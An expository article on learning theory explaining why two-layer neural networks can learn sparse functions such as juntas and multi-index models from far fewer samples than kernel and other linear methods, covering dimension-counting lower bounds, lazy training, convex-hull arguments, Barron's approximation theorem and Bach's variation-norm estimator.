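# Why neural networks need fewer samples than linear methods on sparse functions, and why efficient training was missing

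## What does it mean to learn a sparse function, and what counts as a linear method?

Supervised learning means learning to predict a label from an input, using examples of both. Fashion-MNIST, for instance, has 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each, so a program that tells shirts from shoes computes a function of 784 variables. A function of many variables is *sparse* if only a few of them, or a few weighted sums of them, affect its value. Over roughly the past decade, statisticians and computer scientists have proved that neural networks can learn sparse functions from far fewer examples than kernel methods, random features and other linear methods, which learn weights for a fixed list of features. Many of those proofs show that a good network exists, or that the best-fitting network would predict well, but give no practical way to find it.

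### Test error and the curse of dimensionality

In regression, a method receives n examples. Example i consists of an input x_i, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y_i, which equals f₀(x_i) plus random noise. The target f₀ is unknown. The method uses the examples to compute a function f, whose test error is the average of (y − f(x))² over fresh examples from the same source. Even f₀ has some test error because of the noise. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, subtract this unavoidable part, leaving the average of (f₀(x) − f(x))². Below, "error" means this average.

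The sample complexity of a method is the number of labelled examples it needs to push the error below ε. The definition allows a small probability δ of failure, because any method can fail on an unlucky sample. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits this formulation to Leslie Valiant, who treated running time and number of examples as equally central in his 1984 paper.

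If a regression target f₀ is known only to be smooth, the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. With smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), the best achievable error after n examples shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), a classical rate that Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, takes as a starting point. For β = 2, ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 3,000 examples with 3 inputs, 10 million with 10 inputs, and 10^52 with 100 inputs. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it applies to neural networks too, since the rate limits every possible estimator. (The name also covers a milder problem, a sample complexity like d^k whose exponent k rises with the complexity of the target.) Learning from fewer examples requires stronger assumptions about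 f₀.

### Three kinds of simple target

The simplest extra assumption is that f₀ depends on only k of the d coordinates, where k is small and we don't know which coordinates they are. When inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, computer scientists call such a function a k-junta. The product of three unknown coordinates is the standard example, and we use it often below.

A looser assumption lets the target depend on every coordinate, but only through a few weighted sums. In a *multi-index model* the target is f₀(x) = g(Lx), where L is an unknown matrix with r rows and g is a function of r variables, often unknown as well. With r = 1 this is a *single-index model*, f₀(x) = g(⟨u, x⟩), where u is one hidden direction and ⟨u, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of u and x. Moving x at right angles to u does not change f₀(x). A function of k coordinates is the special case in which the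 rows of L point along coordinate axes. Searching for directions differs from searching for coordinates because there are finitely many sets of k coordinates but a continuum of directions.

Schmidt-Hieber instead assumes that f₀ is a chain of functions, each applied to the outputs of the one before, and that every component in the chain depends on only a few variables. For example, a function of 1,024 inputs might combine them in pairs, using a function of two variables for each pair, then combine the 512 results in the same way, and so on for ten rounds until one number is left. This function is simple only because each of its 1,023 components is simple. It depends on all 1,024 inputs and generally can't be reduced to a small set of directions, so it isn't sparse in the sense above.

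### The two-layer network, and what a linear method keeps fixed

The network in most of this theory has two layers:

f(x) = a₁ σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + a₂ σ(⟨w₂, x⟩) + … + a_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩)

Each of the N terms is a neuron. The activation σ is a fixed function of one variable, most often the ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and 0. Each inner weight w_j is a list of d numbers and each output weight a_j is a single number, so there are N(d+1) numbers to train.

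The word "sparse" is also applied to networks, which causes confusion. Schmidt-Hieber calls a *network* s-sparse if at most s of its weights are non-zero, which describes the formula rather than the function it computes. One ReLU neuron that sums 1,000 inputs has about a thousand non-zero weights, very few by the standards of a large network, but its output depends on every input. Conversely, the network (x₁+x₂)₊ − (−x₁−x₂)₊ + (x₁−x₂)₊ − (x₂−x₁)₊, where (t)₊ is the ReLU, has no zero weights but equals 2x₁, which depends on only one input.

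A linear method fixes a feature map ψ, which turns each input into a possibly infinite list of features, before seeing any labels. It predicts f(x) = ⟨a, ψ(x)⟩ and uses the labels only to choose the weights a. In the general definition in *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), the method picks the a that minimises a loss on the training data plus a penalty λ‖a‖². The prediction is linear in a, but the features can be nonlinear in x, so fitting a cubic polynomial by least squares is a linear method.

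Under this definition, the fitted function lies in a space of at most n dimensions (or q, if there are only q features) that depends on the inputs and ψ but not on the labels. Later proofs rely mainly on this fact. To check it, we can write a as a combination of ψ(x₁), …, ψ(x_n) plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder adds to the penalty without changing any of the n fitted values, so it must be zero at the minimiser. The labels therefore only determine which function in that space is fitted. Abbe and colleagues use this to prove that every linear method needs on the order of d³ examples to learn a product of three unknown coordinates.

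Ridge regression on the raw inputs is the case ψ(x) = x. Kernel ridge regression uses the features only through a similarity function K(x, x′) = ⟨ψ(x), ψ(x′)⟩, so having infinitely many features adds no computation. Its prediction is c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_nK(x, x_n), with coefficients c = (λI + K_n)⁻¹y, where K_n is the n-by-n table of similarities between training inputs and y is the list of labels. The matrix (λI + K_n)⁻¹ doesn't depend on the labels. The random features method takes the two-layer formula, draws the inner weights w_j at random, freezes them, and fits only the output weights a_j, so its features σ(⟨w_j, x⟩) don't depend on the labels either.

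Lazily trained networks are the surprising members of the family, because there gradient descent does adjust all the weights. Collect them into one long vector θ, with starting value θ₀. If training moves θ only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the trained network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a feature map that depends on the input and the random starting weights but not on the labels. For the two-layer network, its entries are σ(⟨w_j, x⟩), the derivatives with respect to the output weights, and a_j σ′(⟨w_j, x⟩)x, the derivatives with respect to the inner weights, all evaluated at the starting weights. These features therefore stay fixed even as the inner weights change during training. In a very wide network, their kernel is the *neural tangent kernel*.

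*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traces this behavior, called lazy training, to the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large number α and starts at zero, the weights need to move only by about 1/α to change the predictions by a fixed amount. The curvature that the Taylor expansion ignores then contributes about α · (1/α)² = 1/α, which vanishes as α grows. Wide networks are often lazy because of the factor that usually stands in front of the sum over neurons, not because of width alone. A network with N neurons becomes lazy as N grows if this factor is 1/√N, but not if it is 1/N, in which case the inner weights can move far even at infinite width.

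Lazy training led to higher test error in experiments by Chizat and colleagues. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 100-dimensional inputs whose labels came from a network of three neurons. As they increased the size of the starting weights, test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. The opposite of lazy training is *feature learning*, in which the inner weights change enough for the features to match the target.

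A procedure that starts with a million features and keeps the twenty that correlate best with the labels is not a linear method under this definition, even though it involves no neural network.

### Enough examples and enough time

Sample complexity can mean either the number of examples that suffice with unlimited computing power or the number that suffice for an algorithm that must run in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

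Suppose each input is a list of d = 1,000 random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, in unknown positions, without noise. There are 166,167,000 possible triples. The product of a wrong triple equals the label on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong triple matches all 40 labels in a random sample of 40 examples with probability 2^(−40). The expected number of wrong triples that do so is 166,167,000 × 2^(−40), or about 0.00015, so 40 examples almost always identify the right triple. 27 examples can't do so reliably, because 27 labels can form only 134,217,728 patterns, which is fewer than the number of triples.

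This also holds beyond products. Servedio explains that for any finite list H of candidates, (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough for a candidate that fits them all to have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For labels with two values, error means the fraction of wrong predictions. This number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the formula doesn't give a way to find one that fits.

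The obvious way to find the three positions is to test every triple, which a laptop can manage. For ten positions, about 90 examples are still plenty, but there are roughly 2.6 × 10^23 sets to test, which would take some eight million years at a billion tests a second. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accuracy of a wrong guess reveals nothing about which of its positions are right, so a triple with two correct positions does no better than one with none.

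If the signs in this puzzle are written as bits, the label is the sum, modulo 2, of the hidden bits, so each example is a linear equation in 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time once there are slightly more than 1,000 examples, however many positions are involved. An algorithm in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* also runs in polynomial time and needs only on the order of d^(1−1/k) log d examples for k positions. Both methods depend on perfect labels. If a small share of the labels are flipped at random, the equations contradict one another, whereas exhaustive search still works with some more examples by keeping the triple that agrees with the labels most often. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), every algorithm in the literature for the noisy problem takes time d^(ck),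 for some constant c below 1.

For fixed k, d^k is a polynomial in d, just as d³ is, so "polynomial time" is too loose a goal here. People want a running time whose exponent does not grow with k. The best running time that *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) reports for general k-juntas on uniformly random inputs is about d^(0.6k).

The search is far larger for hidden directions. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) gives about dr/ε² as the number of examples needed to locate r directions to accuracy ε. The estimator behind this figure lays a fine grid over all r-dimensional subspaces and picks the grid point under which the data are most likely, but the number of grid points is exponential in dr. With d = 1000, one direction and ε = 0.1, this means about 100,000 examples and roughly 10^1000 candidates. When the data suffice but no known polynomial-time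 algorithm can use them, the situation is usually called a *computational-statistical gap*, as in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026).

### Fixed dimension or growing dimension

Theorems also differ in whether the dimension d grows with the sample size n. Schmidt-Hieber holds d fixed and lets n grow, as is usual in nonparametric statistics. The result is a rate, such as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and a better method has a better exponent. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) lets d and n go to infinity together. *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the same, taking n to be of order d^γ and deriving the error of kernel ridge regression. In that setting, methods are compared by how many samples they need,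 expressed as a power of d.

Results from one setting can't be applied to the other just by plugging in values of n and d. With d = 1000, β = 2 and a billion examples (n = d³), the fixed-dimension rate predicts that the error falls by only about 8 percent. Yet a quadratic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, and ordinary least squares would recover them from far fewer than a billion examples. The rate describes the worst smooth function, and its constants may depend on d in any way. Hidden constants can also make a bound look better than it is. A fixed-dimension bound of the form C/√n seems to avoid the curse of dimensionality, but if C grows exponentially with d, the bound is worthless at n = d².

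## Why do linear methods need so many samples on sparse functions?

With n samples, a linear method uses the labels only to choose a function from a space of at most n dimensions, but there are usually far more than n sparse functions that the target could be. For example, a space with a few thousand dimensions can closely approximate only a tiny fraction of the 166,167,000 possible products of three out of 1,000 signs.

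### Counting dimensions

We can treat functions as vectors. The inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x) over random inputs, so the squared norm ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)². If each input is a list of random signs, a product of three of them has norm 1, because its square is always 1. Two different products are orthogonal, because multiplying them leaves at least one sign unpaired, and that sign makes the average zero.

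Now let φ₁, …, φ_N be any N orthogonal targets with norm 1, and let W be the space from which the method picks its output. W has m ≤ n dimensions and an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_m. The function in W closest to φ_i is the projection of φ_i onto W, so the error on φ_i is at least

1 − (⟨u₁, φ_i⟩² + … + ⟨u_m, φ_i⟩²).

The bracket is the share of φ_i's squared norm that W captures. To bound its average over the N targets, add up the squares one basis function at a time. For u₁ alone, the sum ⟨u₁, φ₁⟩² + … + ⟨u₁, φ_N⟩² is at most ‖u₁‖² = 1, since the squared components of a vector along orthogonal directions can't add up to more than its squared length (Bessel's inequality). The m basis functions together therefore capture at most m of the N units of squared norm, which gives

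average error ≥ 1 − m/N ≥ 1 − n/N.

Hsu (2025) gives this proof in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron.

For products of three signs out of 1,000, a linear method needs at least 0.9 × 166,167,000 examples, or about 150 million, to reach an average error of 0.1. After a million examples, its average error is still at least about 0.994, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Exhaustive search needs about 40 examples. Linear methods can nearly match the bound, because least squares with all 166,167,000 products as features is a linear method, and it recovers a noiseless target exactly once the examples determine all the coefficients. For products of k signs out of d, reaching an average error of ε takes at least (1 − ε) times the number of k-element subsets of the d inputs, which grows like d^k.

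The proof assumes nothing about noise or running time, and the inputs don't have to be random. Hsu applies this to learners that choose all their inputs before receiving any labels. In that setting, some polynomial-time algorithms outside the kernel family can learn a product of k signs from a number of examples polynomial in k and log d. Choosing the inputs doesn't help a kernel method, because its output still lies in an n-dimensional space that the labels can't change.

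Adding features doesn't remove the need for samples either, because the bound from Abbe and colleagues depends on the smaller of n and the number of features. For the same reason, a random features model with a million neurons has an average error of at least 0.994 on the triple products, however much data it is trained on.

Many sparse targets aren't orthogonal to one another. For example, functions of the form x_i + x_i x_j + x_i x_j x_k with different choices of i, j and k often share a term. Abbe and colleagues handle this by considering only the cubic term of each target. The cubic terms of different triples are orthogonal, and when the functions are scaled to norm 1, each carries a third of the squared norm. The average error of a linear method is therefore at least (1/3)(1 − n/N), where n is the number of examples and N is the number of triples. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes at least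 about 116 million examples when d = 1000. The two easier terms don't help a linear method find the cubic one. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) contains an analogous bound for Gaussian inputs, where the number of samples again depends on the degree of the target.

### Kernels learn one degree at a time

An average over 166 million targets doesn't show whether a particular target is hard for a particular kernel. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) answers that question for each target, for the most common kernels. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the kernels are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating x and x′ together leaves K(x, x′) unchanged. On a sphere, such a kernel depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant if the starting weights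 are independent Gaussians.

Fix a whole number l and let d grow. Split the target into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most l and the remainder, which they call the part of degree above l. There are two results:

- If n is at most d^(l+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, every method that uses such a kernel has an error at least as large as the squared norm of the remainder, up to a vanishing term.
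- If n is also much larger than d^l log d, and the kernel gives enough weight to each degree up to l, kernel ridge regression achieves this error.

When the number of examples n is between d^l and d^(l+1), the method learns essentially only the part of the target of degree at most l. Plotted against log n / log d, the error falls in steps near whole numbers. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, yet no such kernel beats the constant prediction 0 until n is close to d³.

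The dimension argument explains most of this. On the sphere, the polynomials of degree k that are orthogonal to everything of lower degree form a space of about d^k/k! dimensions, which is 167,166,000 for d = 1000 and k = 3. Take one cubic target from this space and consider all its rotations. By much the same counting as before, an n-dimensional space captures at most n/167,166,000 of the squared norm on average over these rotations. The kernel and the input distribution are both rotationally symmetric, so the method's expected error is the same for every rotation of the target. The average bound therefore applies to the original target, and with a million examples the method captures at most 0.6 percent of its squared norm in expectation.

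Limited width has the same effect as limited data. With unlimited examples and between d^l and d^(l+1) neurons, random features fit only the part of degree at most l. A network linearised in its inner weights reaches degree l + 1, because each neuron has d adjustable parameters instead of one. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a simple quadratic function with up to 100 inputs, and the linearised network did no better than a constant on a cubic function with 30 and 50 inputs.

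*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) extends the lower bound from inputs on the sphere to Gaussian inputs, for neural tangent kernels and certain polynomial targets. The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction.

### A single neuron separates kernels from gradient descent

A lower bound for kernels alone doesn't show that networks do better. Ghorbani and colleagues show a gap between the two using a target that is a single neuron, f₀(x) = σ(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* is an unknown vector of length 1.

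In high dimension, ⟨w*, x⟩ behaves like a standard Gaussian variable, so the degree-l part of the theorem depends only on σ. With between d^l and d^(l+1) examples, the kernel's error converges to the mean squared error of the best degree-l polynomial approximation to σ under the Gaussian distribution. If σ isn't a polynomial, this limit is positive for every l, so the kernel's error stays above a positive constant when n is any fixed power of d.

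Gradient descent on a single neuron does far better than linear methods. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) minimise the average of (y_i − σ(⟨w, x_i⟩))² over w. They assume that σ is strictly increasing and has three bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. The average isn't convex in w, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck.

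To see why it doesn't, look first at the error with unlimited data. Its derivative at w in the direction w − w* is twice the average of

(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨w*, x⟩)) · σ′(⟨w, x⟩) · (⟨w, x⟩ − ⟨w*, x⟩).

Since σ is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, and the middle one is positive. The derivative is therefore positive everywhere except at w*, so moving straight towards w* always reduces the error. A finite sample could still create false minima. Mei and colleagues prove that once n exceeds a constant times d log d, the sample gradient and the matrix of second derivatives are close to their unlimited-data versions at all w in a fixed ball at once. Only one minimum then remains, and gradient descent started from w = 0 approaches it at a geometric rate that doesn't depend on d or n. The resulting squared prediction error is of order (d log d)/n.

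How large is the constant error that kernels are left with? It has a closed form when σ(t) = Φ(at), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and a sets the steepness. With s = a²/(1 + a²), the share of the variance of σ that lies in degree k is the degree-k term of the Taylor series of arcsin(s), divided by arcsin(s). Only odd degrees appear, which gives the following shares of the variance left unlearned:

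| Number of examples | σ(t) = Φ(t) | σ(t) = Φ(3t) |
|---|---|---|
| between d and d³ | 4.5% | 20% |
| between d³ and d⁵ | 0.5% | 9% |
| between d⁵ and d⁷ | 0.08% | 5% |

For a gentle neuron, a kernel with somewhat more than d examples already gets the error down to 5 percent, so the separation matters only for high accuracy. With d = 1000, getting the error below 0.5 percent would take on the order of 10¹⁵ examples. For a steep neuron, the kernel does badly at any realistic sample size.

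The comparison also favours the network because the algorithm of Mei and colleagues is given σ and fits exactly one neuron, leaving only the vector w* to learn. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to extend the separation to smooth functions of several hidden directions. Kernels fail on these functions for the same reason, and networks with a bounded number of neurons can approximate them well. But in 2020 Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general result showing that gradient descent finds such networks.

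### Linear estimators can't separate a class from its mixtures

Statisticians have a second argument, which is older and applies even when there is only one input. It concerns estimators whose prediction is linear in the labels. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, write them as

f(x) = y₁φ₁(x) + … + y_nφ_n(x),

where the functions φ_i may depend on all the training inputs in any way, but not on the labels. Kernel ridge regression has this form. A kernel method with a loss other than the squared error usually doesn't, though the dimension argument still covers it.

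Suppose a linear estimator has an error of at most r on each of two targets, f and g, and let h = f/2 + g/2. With the same inputs and noise, the labels for h are the averages of the labels for f and g. Because the prediction is linear in the labels, the prediction for h is the average of the predictions for f and g, and its deviation from h(x) is the average of their deviations from f(x) and g(x). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the error on h is also at most r. The same holds for mixtures of any number of targets in any proportions. The set of all these mixtures is the convex hull of the class, and Hayakawa and Suzuki conclude that the best worst-case error of a linear estimator is the same on the hull as on the class. Their theorem also covers estimators with an added term that doesn't depend on the labels.

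This hurts linear methods when the class is small and its hull is large, which is typical of sparse functions. One example is the class of step functions of d inputs between 0 and 1, which jump from 0 to 1 when one particular input passes a threshold, such as "x₇ is at least 0.3". Each is specified by just the name of the input and the threshold. The average of 100 steps in x₇ with thresholds 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 is a staircase that stays within 0.01 of the straight line x₇. Other weighted averages of steps in x₇ come arbitrarily close to any increasing curve from 0 to 1. Mixing steps in different inputs gives functions that depend on all d of them, such as the average of x₁, …, x_d. A linear estimator that does well on every step function must do equally well on all of these mixtures.

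Hayakawa and Suzuki study piecewise constant functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with at most k jumps, whose total height is bounded. The closure of this class's convex hull contains every function whose total movement up and down is below the same bound, so the worst-case error of any linear estimator shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2). A deep network can reach n^(−1), up to logarithms, though Hayakawa and Suzuki assume that training finds the best fit.

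A moving average shows where the n^(−1/2) comes from. If it averages the labels over a window of width b, it blurs the jump over a stretch of length about b, which adds an error of order b. Noise adds another 1/(nb), because each window contains about nb points. The total error is smallest when b is about n^(−1/2), and with 10,000 examples it is around 0.01. An estimator that uses the labels to locate the jump can average over the whole flat stretch on each side, and its error is around 0.0001 (ignoring constants in both cases).

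Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, had already found a similar gap for functions of bounded total variation. Linear methods achieve a rate of n^(−1/2) on these functions, while the best possible rate is n^(−2/3). They explain that a linear method smooths either too much at the jumps or too little on the flat parts. They instead expand the data in wavelets, which are small localised waves, and set every coefficient below the noise level to zero. The method isn't linear because the labels decide which features are kept. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) reviews earlier work by Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990), which observed that linear procedures perform poorly when a function class isn't convex enough.

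Hayakawa and Suzuki use the hull to explain several gaps that others had proved separately, including Schmidt-Hieber's for wavelet series. The argument also applies to the class of all single neurons σ(⟨w, x⟩) and their negatives, with w of length at most 1. Mixtures of these are two-layer networks with any number of neurons, where the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1. A linear estimator's worst-case error on single neurons is therefore no smaller than its worst-case error on all of these networks. *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (2022) applies the same reasoning to targets that are small ReLU networks, and finds that linear estimators suffer from the curse of dimensionality because the hull is so large.

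### Kernels that escape the bounds

The dimension bound is an average and the hull bound is a worst case, so neither rules out a linear method that happens to suit the target. Someone who knows which three signs matter can use a kernel that ignores the other 997. Three signs have only eight possible combinations, and it takes about 22 random examples, on average, to see them all. Knowing only that the three signs are among 20 particular inputs also helps, because it reduces the number of possible products from 166 million to 1,140.

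Ghorbani and colleagues tried something similar in simulations on the cubic target that the linearised network had failed to learn. That target was a sum of functions of single coordinates. They drew new random features with inner weights along the coordinate axes, and the error fell well below that of a constant prediction, though the method was still linear. They chose the axes because they knew the target. Their theorem doesn't cover this kind of kernel, because it isn't rotation-invariant.

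The bounds also don't cover procedures that use the labels to select features. In that case the space W depends on the target, so the proof can't average over all targets with W held fixed. The polynomial-degree theorem also assumes the inputs spread evenly in all directions. Kernels can need far fewer examples when the inputs vary mostly along a few directions.

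## How can a wide two-layer network adapt to a few unknown directions?

A linear method fails on sparse functions because its features are fixed independently of the labels. In a two-layer network, training can align each neuron with a direction the function depends on. This flexibility also makes it easier to fit noise, especially in a very wide network, which has many neurons to adjust. The solution is to limit the sum of the absolute values of the output weights instead of the number of neurons.

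### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured how much a function f oscillates. The Fourier transform f̂ writes f as a mixture of waves. A wave with frequency vector ω varies only along the direction of ω, and it oscillates faster the longer ω is. Barron's measure adds up the strengths of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

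C_f = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω.

If C_f is finite and σ is a sigmoid, meaning it goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, then for every N some network of N neurons has an average squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/N on a ball of radius r. The exponent of N doesn't depend on the dimension d.

Each wave depends only on the projection ⟨ω, x⟩, and over a distance of 2r across the ball it rises and falls by at most 2r‖ω‖ in total. It is therefore a mixture of steps in ⟨ω, x⟩ whose absolute weights sum to at most 2r‖ω‖. Adding the waves gives f, apart from a constant, as a mixture of steps with total absolute weight V ≤ 2rC_f.

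We then draw N of these steps at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, and give each one the output weight V/N or −V/N, matching the sign of its original weight. At any x, the expected output of the resulting network equals the target. The output is a mean of N independent terms of size at most V, so its variance is at most V²/N. At least one draw must have a squared error, averaged over x, no larger than the expected value, so some network with N steps has mean squared error at most V²/N. The argument also works for sigmoids, because a steep sigmoid closely approximates a step.

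Barron also proved, in the 1993 result to which Hsu traces the dimension argument, that for any N fixed basis functions, some function with the same bound on C_f has a squared error at least of the order of N^(−2/d). With d = 100, going from one basis function to a million lowers that limit by only about a quarter, while the same increase in hidden units lowers the bound for networks by a factor of a million.

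The dimension d can still matter through C_f, which may grow exponentially with d. Barron gives many examples where C_f grows only like √d or d, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee such slow growth.

In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron then used the theorem to bound the error of learning from n noisy examples. A network with N neurons has about Nd weights, and fitting them adds an error of order (Nd log n)/n to the approximation error C_f²/N. The sum is smallest when N is about C_f (n/(d log n))^(1/2), which gives a squared error of order C_f ((d log n)/n)^(1/2).

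### Two ways to measure an infinitely wide network

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2017, works with the output weights directly. An infinitely wide network has the form

f(x) = ∫ σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b) dμ(w, b),

where μ spreads positive and negative output weight over all possible neurons. In an ordinary network, μ consists of N spikes and the integral is the usual sum. Many different μ can give the same function f. The *variation norm* γ₁(f) is the smallest total absolute weight among them, and F1 is the space of functions for which it is finite.

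With the ReLU, this definition needs a fixed scale for the neurons. Doubling a neuron's w and b doubles its output, so doing this and halving its output weight leaves f unchanged. Repeating this would push the total weight towards zero. Bach therefore requires the vector (w, b/R) to have length 1/R, where R is an upper bound on the length of the inputs.

The second norm, γ₂, uses squares. Let τ be a fixed probability distribution over neurons, such as the uniform one, and let p be the density of the output weights relative to τ. Over all densities that represent f, γ₁(f) is the smallest value that ∫|p| dτ can approach, and γ₂(f)² is the smallest value of ∫p² dτ. The functions with finite γ₂ form F2, a kernel space whose similarity function K(x, x′) is the average over τ of the product of a neuron's outputs at x and x′. Least squares with a penalty on γ₂² is kernel ridge regression, which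 the random features method approximates by drawing finitely many neurons from τ. Since the average of |p| is at most the square root of the average of p², γ₁ is never larger than γ₂, so F2 lies inside F1.

The two norms are very different for a single neuron. Its γ₁ is at most 1, because it is a network with one output weight equal to 1. To represent it by a density, we can spread the weight evenly over a small patch of similar neurons. If the patch has a share q of all neurons under τ, the density on it must be 1/q. Then ∫|p| dτ = 1, but ∫p² dτ = 1/q, which goes to infinity as the patch shrinks to the single neuron. In high dimension, ∫p² dτ is very large even for a crude patch. With 100 inputs, the neurons whose weight vectors lie within 10 degrees of a given one make up less than 10^(−75) of the total, so ∫p² dτ is more than 10^75. In general no other density avoids the problem, and a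 single neuron lies outside F2.

Functions of one projection behave in the same way. Let f(x) = φ(⟨w, x⟩), where w has length 1 and φ has two derivatives. Taylor's formula with remainder gives, for t between −R and R,

φ(t) = φ(−R) + φ′(−R)(t + R) + ∫ φ″(c) (t − c)₊ dc,

where c runs from −R to R. With t = ⟨w, x⟩, the integral is already an infinitely wide ReLU network. All its neurons point along w, and the neuron with threshold c has output weight φ″(c). Rescaling the neurons to Bach's convention multiplies the weights by at most √2·R, so the integral contributes at most √2·R·∫|φ″| to γ₁(f), and the linear part adds a similar amount. Extra irrelevant inputs change this only if they make R larger.

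In F2, irrelevant inputs do increase the smoothness required. The neurons in the integral lie on a single circle within the sphere of all neurons, and for d ≥ 2 this circle has measure zero under τ. Bach shows that about d/2 bounded derivatives are needed in general to guarantee that a function is in F2 (52 for d = 100), and that depending on only one projection doesn't lower this requirement. For F1, two derivatives of φ are enough. When f depends on s projections, the smoothness that guarantees membership in F1 is what F2 would require for a function of s inputs.

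### Balancing approximation against noise

Bach's estimator is the function with the smallest average loss on the training data among all f with γ₁(f) ≤ δ, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. By a theorem of Carathéodory, there is always a minimiser with at most n neurons. A kernel method also combines n functions, but the inputs alone determine them. Here the labels help to decide which neurons enter, so the dimension bound of the previous section doesn't apply. (The same dependence makes the estimator hard to compute, and Bach knew no polynomial-time algorithm for it.)

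The estimator's expected loss exceeds the target's by at most the approximation error plus the estimation error. The approximation error is how far the best function with γ₁ ≤ δ is from the target. The estimation error is twice the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all functions with γ₁ ≤ δ. A larger δ reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error.

Bach assumes only that the target is a bounded Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope) of s projections. Such a function usually isn't in F1, but some function with γ₁ ≤ δ is within about δ^(−2/(s+1)) of it everywhere, up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on s but not on d. For s = 1, we can check this by joining points on the graph of φ with straight lines. If the points are h apart, the error is of order h. There are about 2R/h corners, and each needs a ReLU with an output weight of at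 most twice the maximum slope, so the total weight is proportional to 1/h. Setting this total equal to δ gives an error proportional to 1/δ.

For the estimation error, Bach uses the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Replace the labels by independent random signs τ₁, …, τ_n and find the function in the class that matches them best. The complexity is the expected value of

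max over f of (1/n)(τ₁f(x₁) + … + τ_n f(x_n)).

A function class that can match any signs has high complexity, and we can learn little about its expected loss from its training loss. The expected gap between the two losses is at most about 2G times the complexity, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

For functions with γ₁ ≤ δ, a mixture of neurons can't match the signs better than its best neuron does, so the maximum over all these infinitely wide networks is δ times the maximum over single neurons. Because the ReLU never increases distances, a standard inequality removes it and changes the bound by at most a constant factor. This leaves the largest inner product of a weight vector of length 1/R with (1/n)(τ₁z₁ + … + τ_n z_n), where z_i is the input x_i with R appended as an extra entry. The sum in brackets is a random walk of n steps, each of length at most √2·R, so the sum has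 length about R√n. The complexity is therefore of order δ/√n, whatever the number of neurons.

Setting δ^(−2/(s+1)) equal to δ/√n gives δ = n^((s+1)/(2(s+3))), and both terms are then n^(−1/(s+3)). The bound also has a factor of R, because the target's values and norm both scale with R. If each input coordinate stays within a fixed range, R grows like √d, and the bound becomes d^(1/2) n^(−1/(s+3)).

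The same calculation gives a bound for each of several assumptions about the target. The table below leaves out constants and factors of log n.

| Assumption about the target | Bound on the excess loss | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, nothing else | n^(−1/(d+3)) | 2^(d+3) times as much |
| Linear function plus a constant | d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Network of k ReLU neurons | k d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
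| Sum of k Lipschitz functions, each of one projection | k d^(1/2) n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Lipschitz function of s projections | d^(1/2) n^(−1/(s+3)) | 2^(s+3) times |

With d = 100 and s = 2, halving the bound takes about 10^31 times as much data in the first row and 32 times as much in the last.

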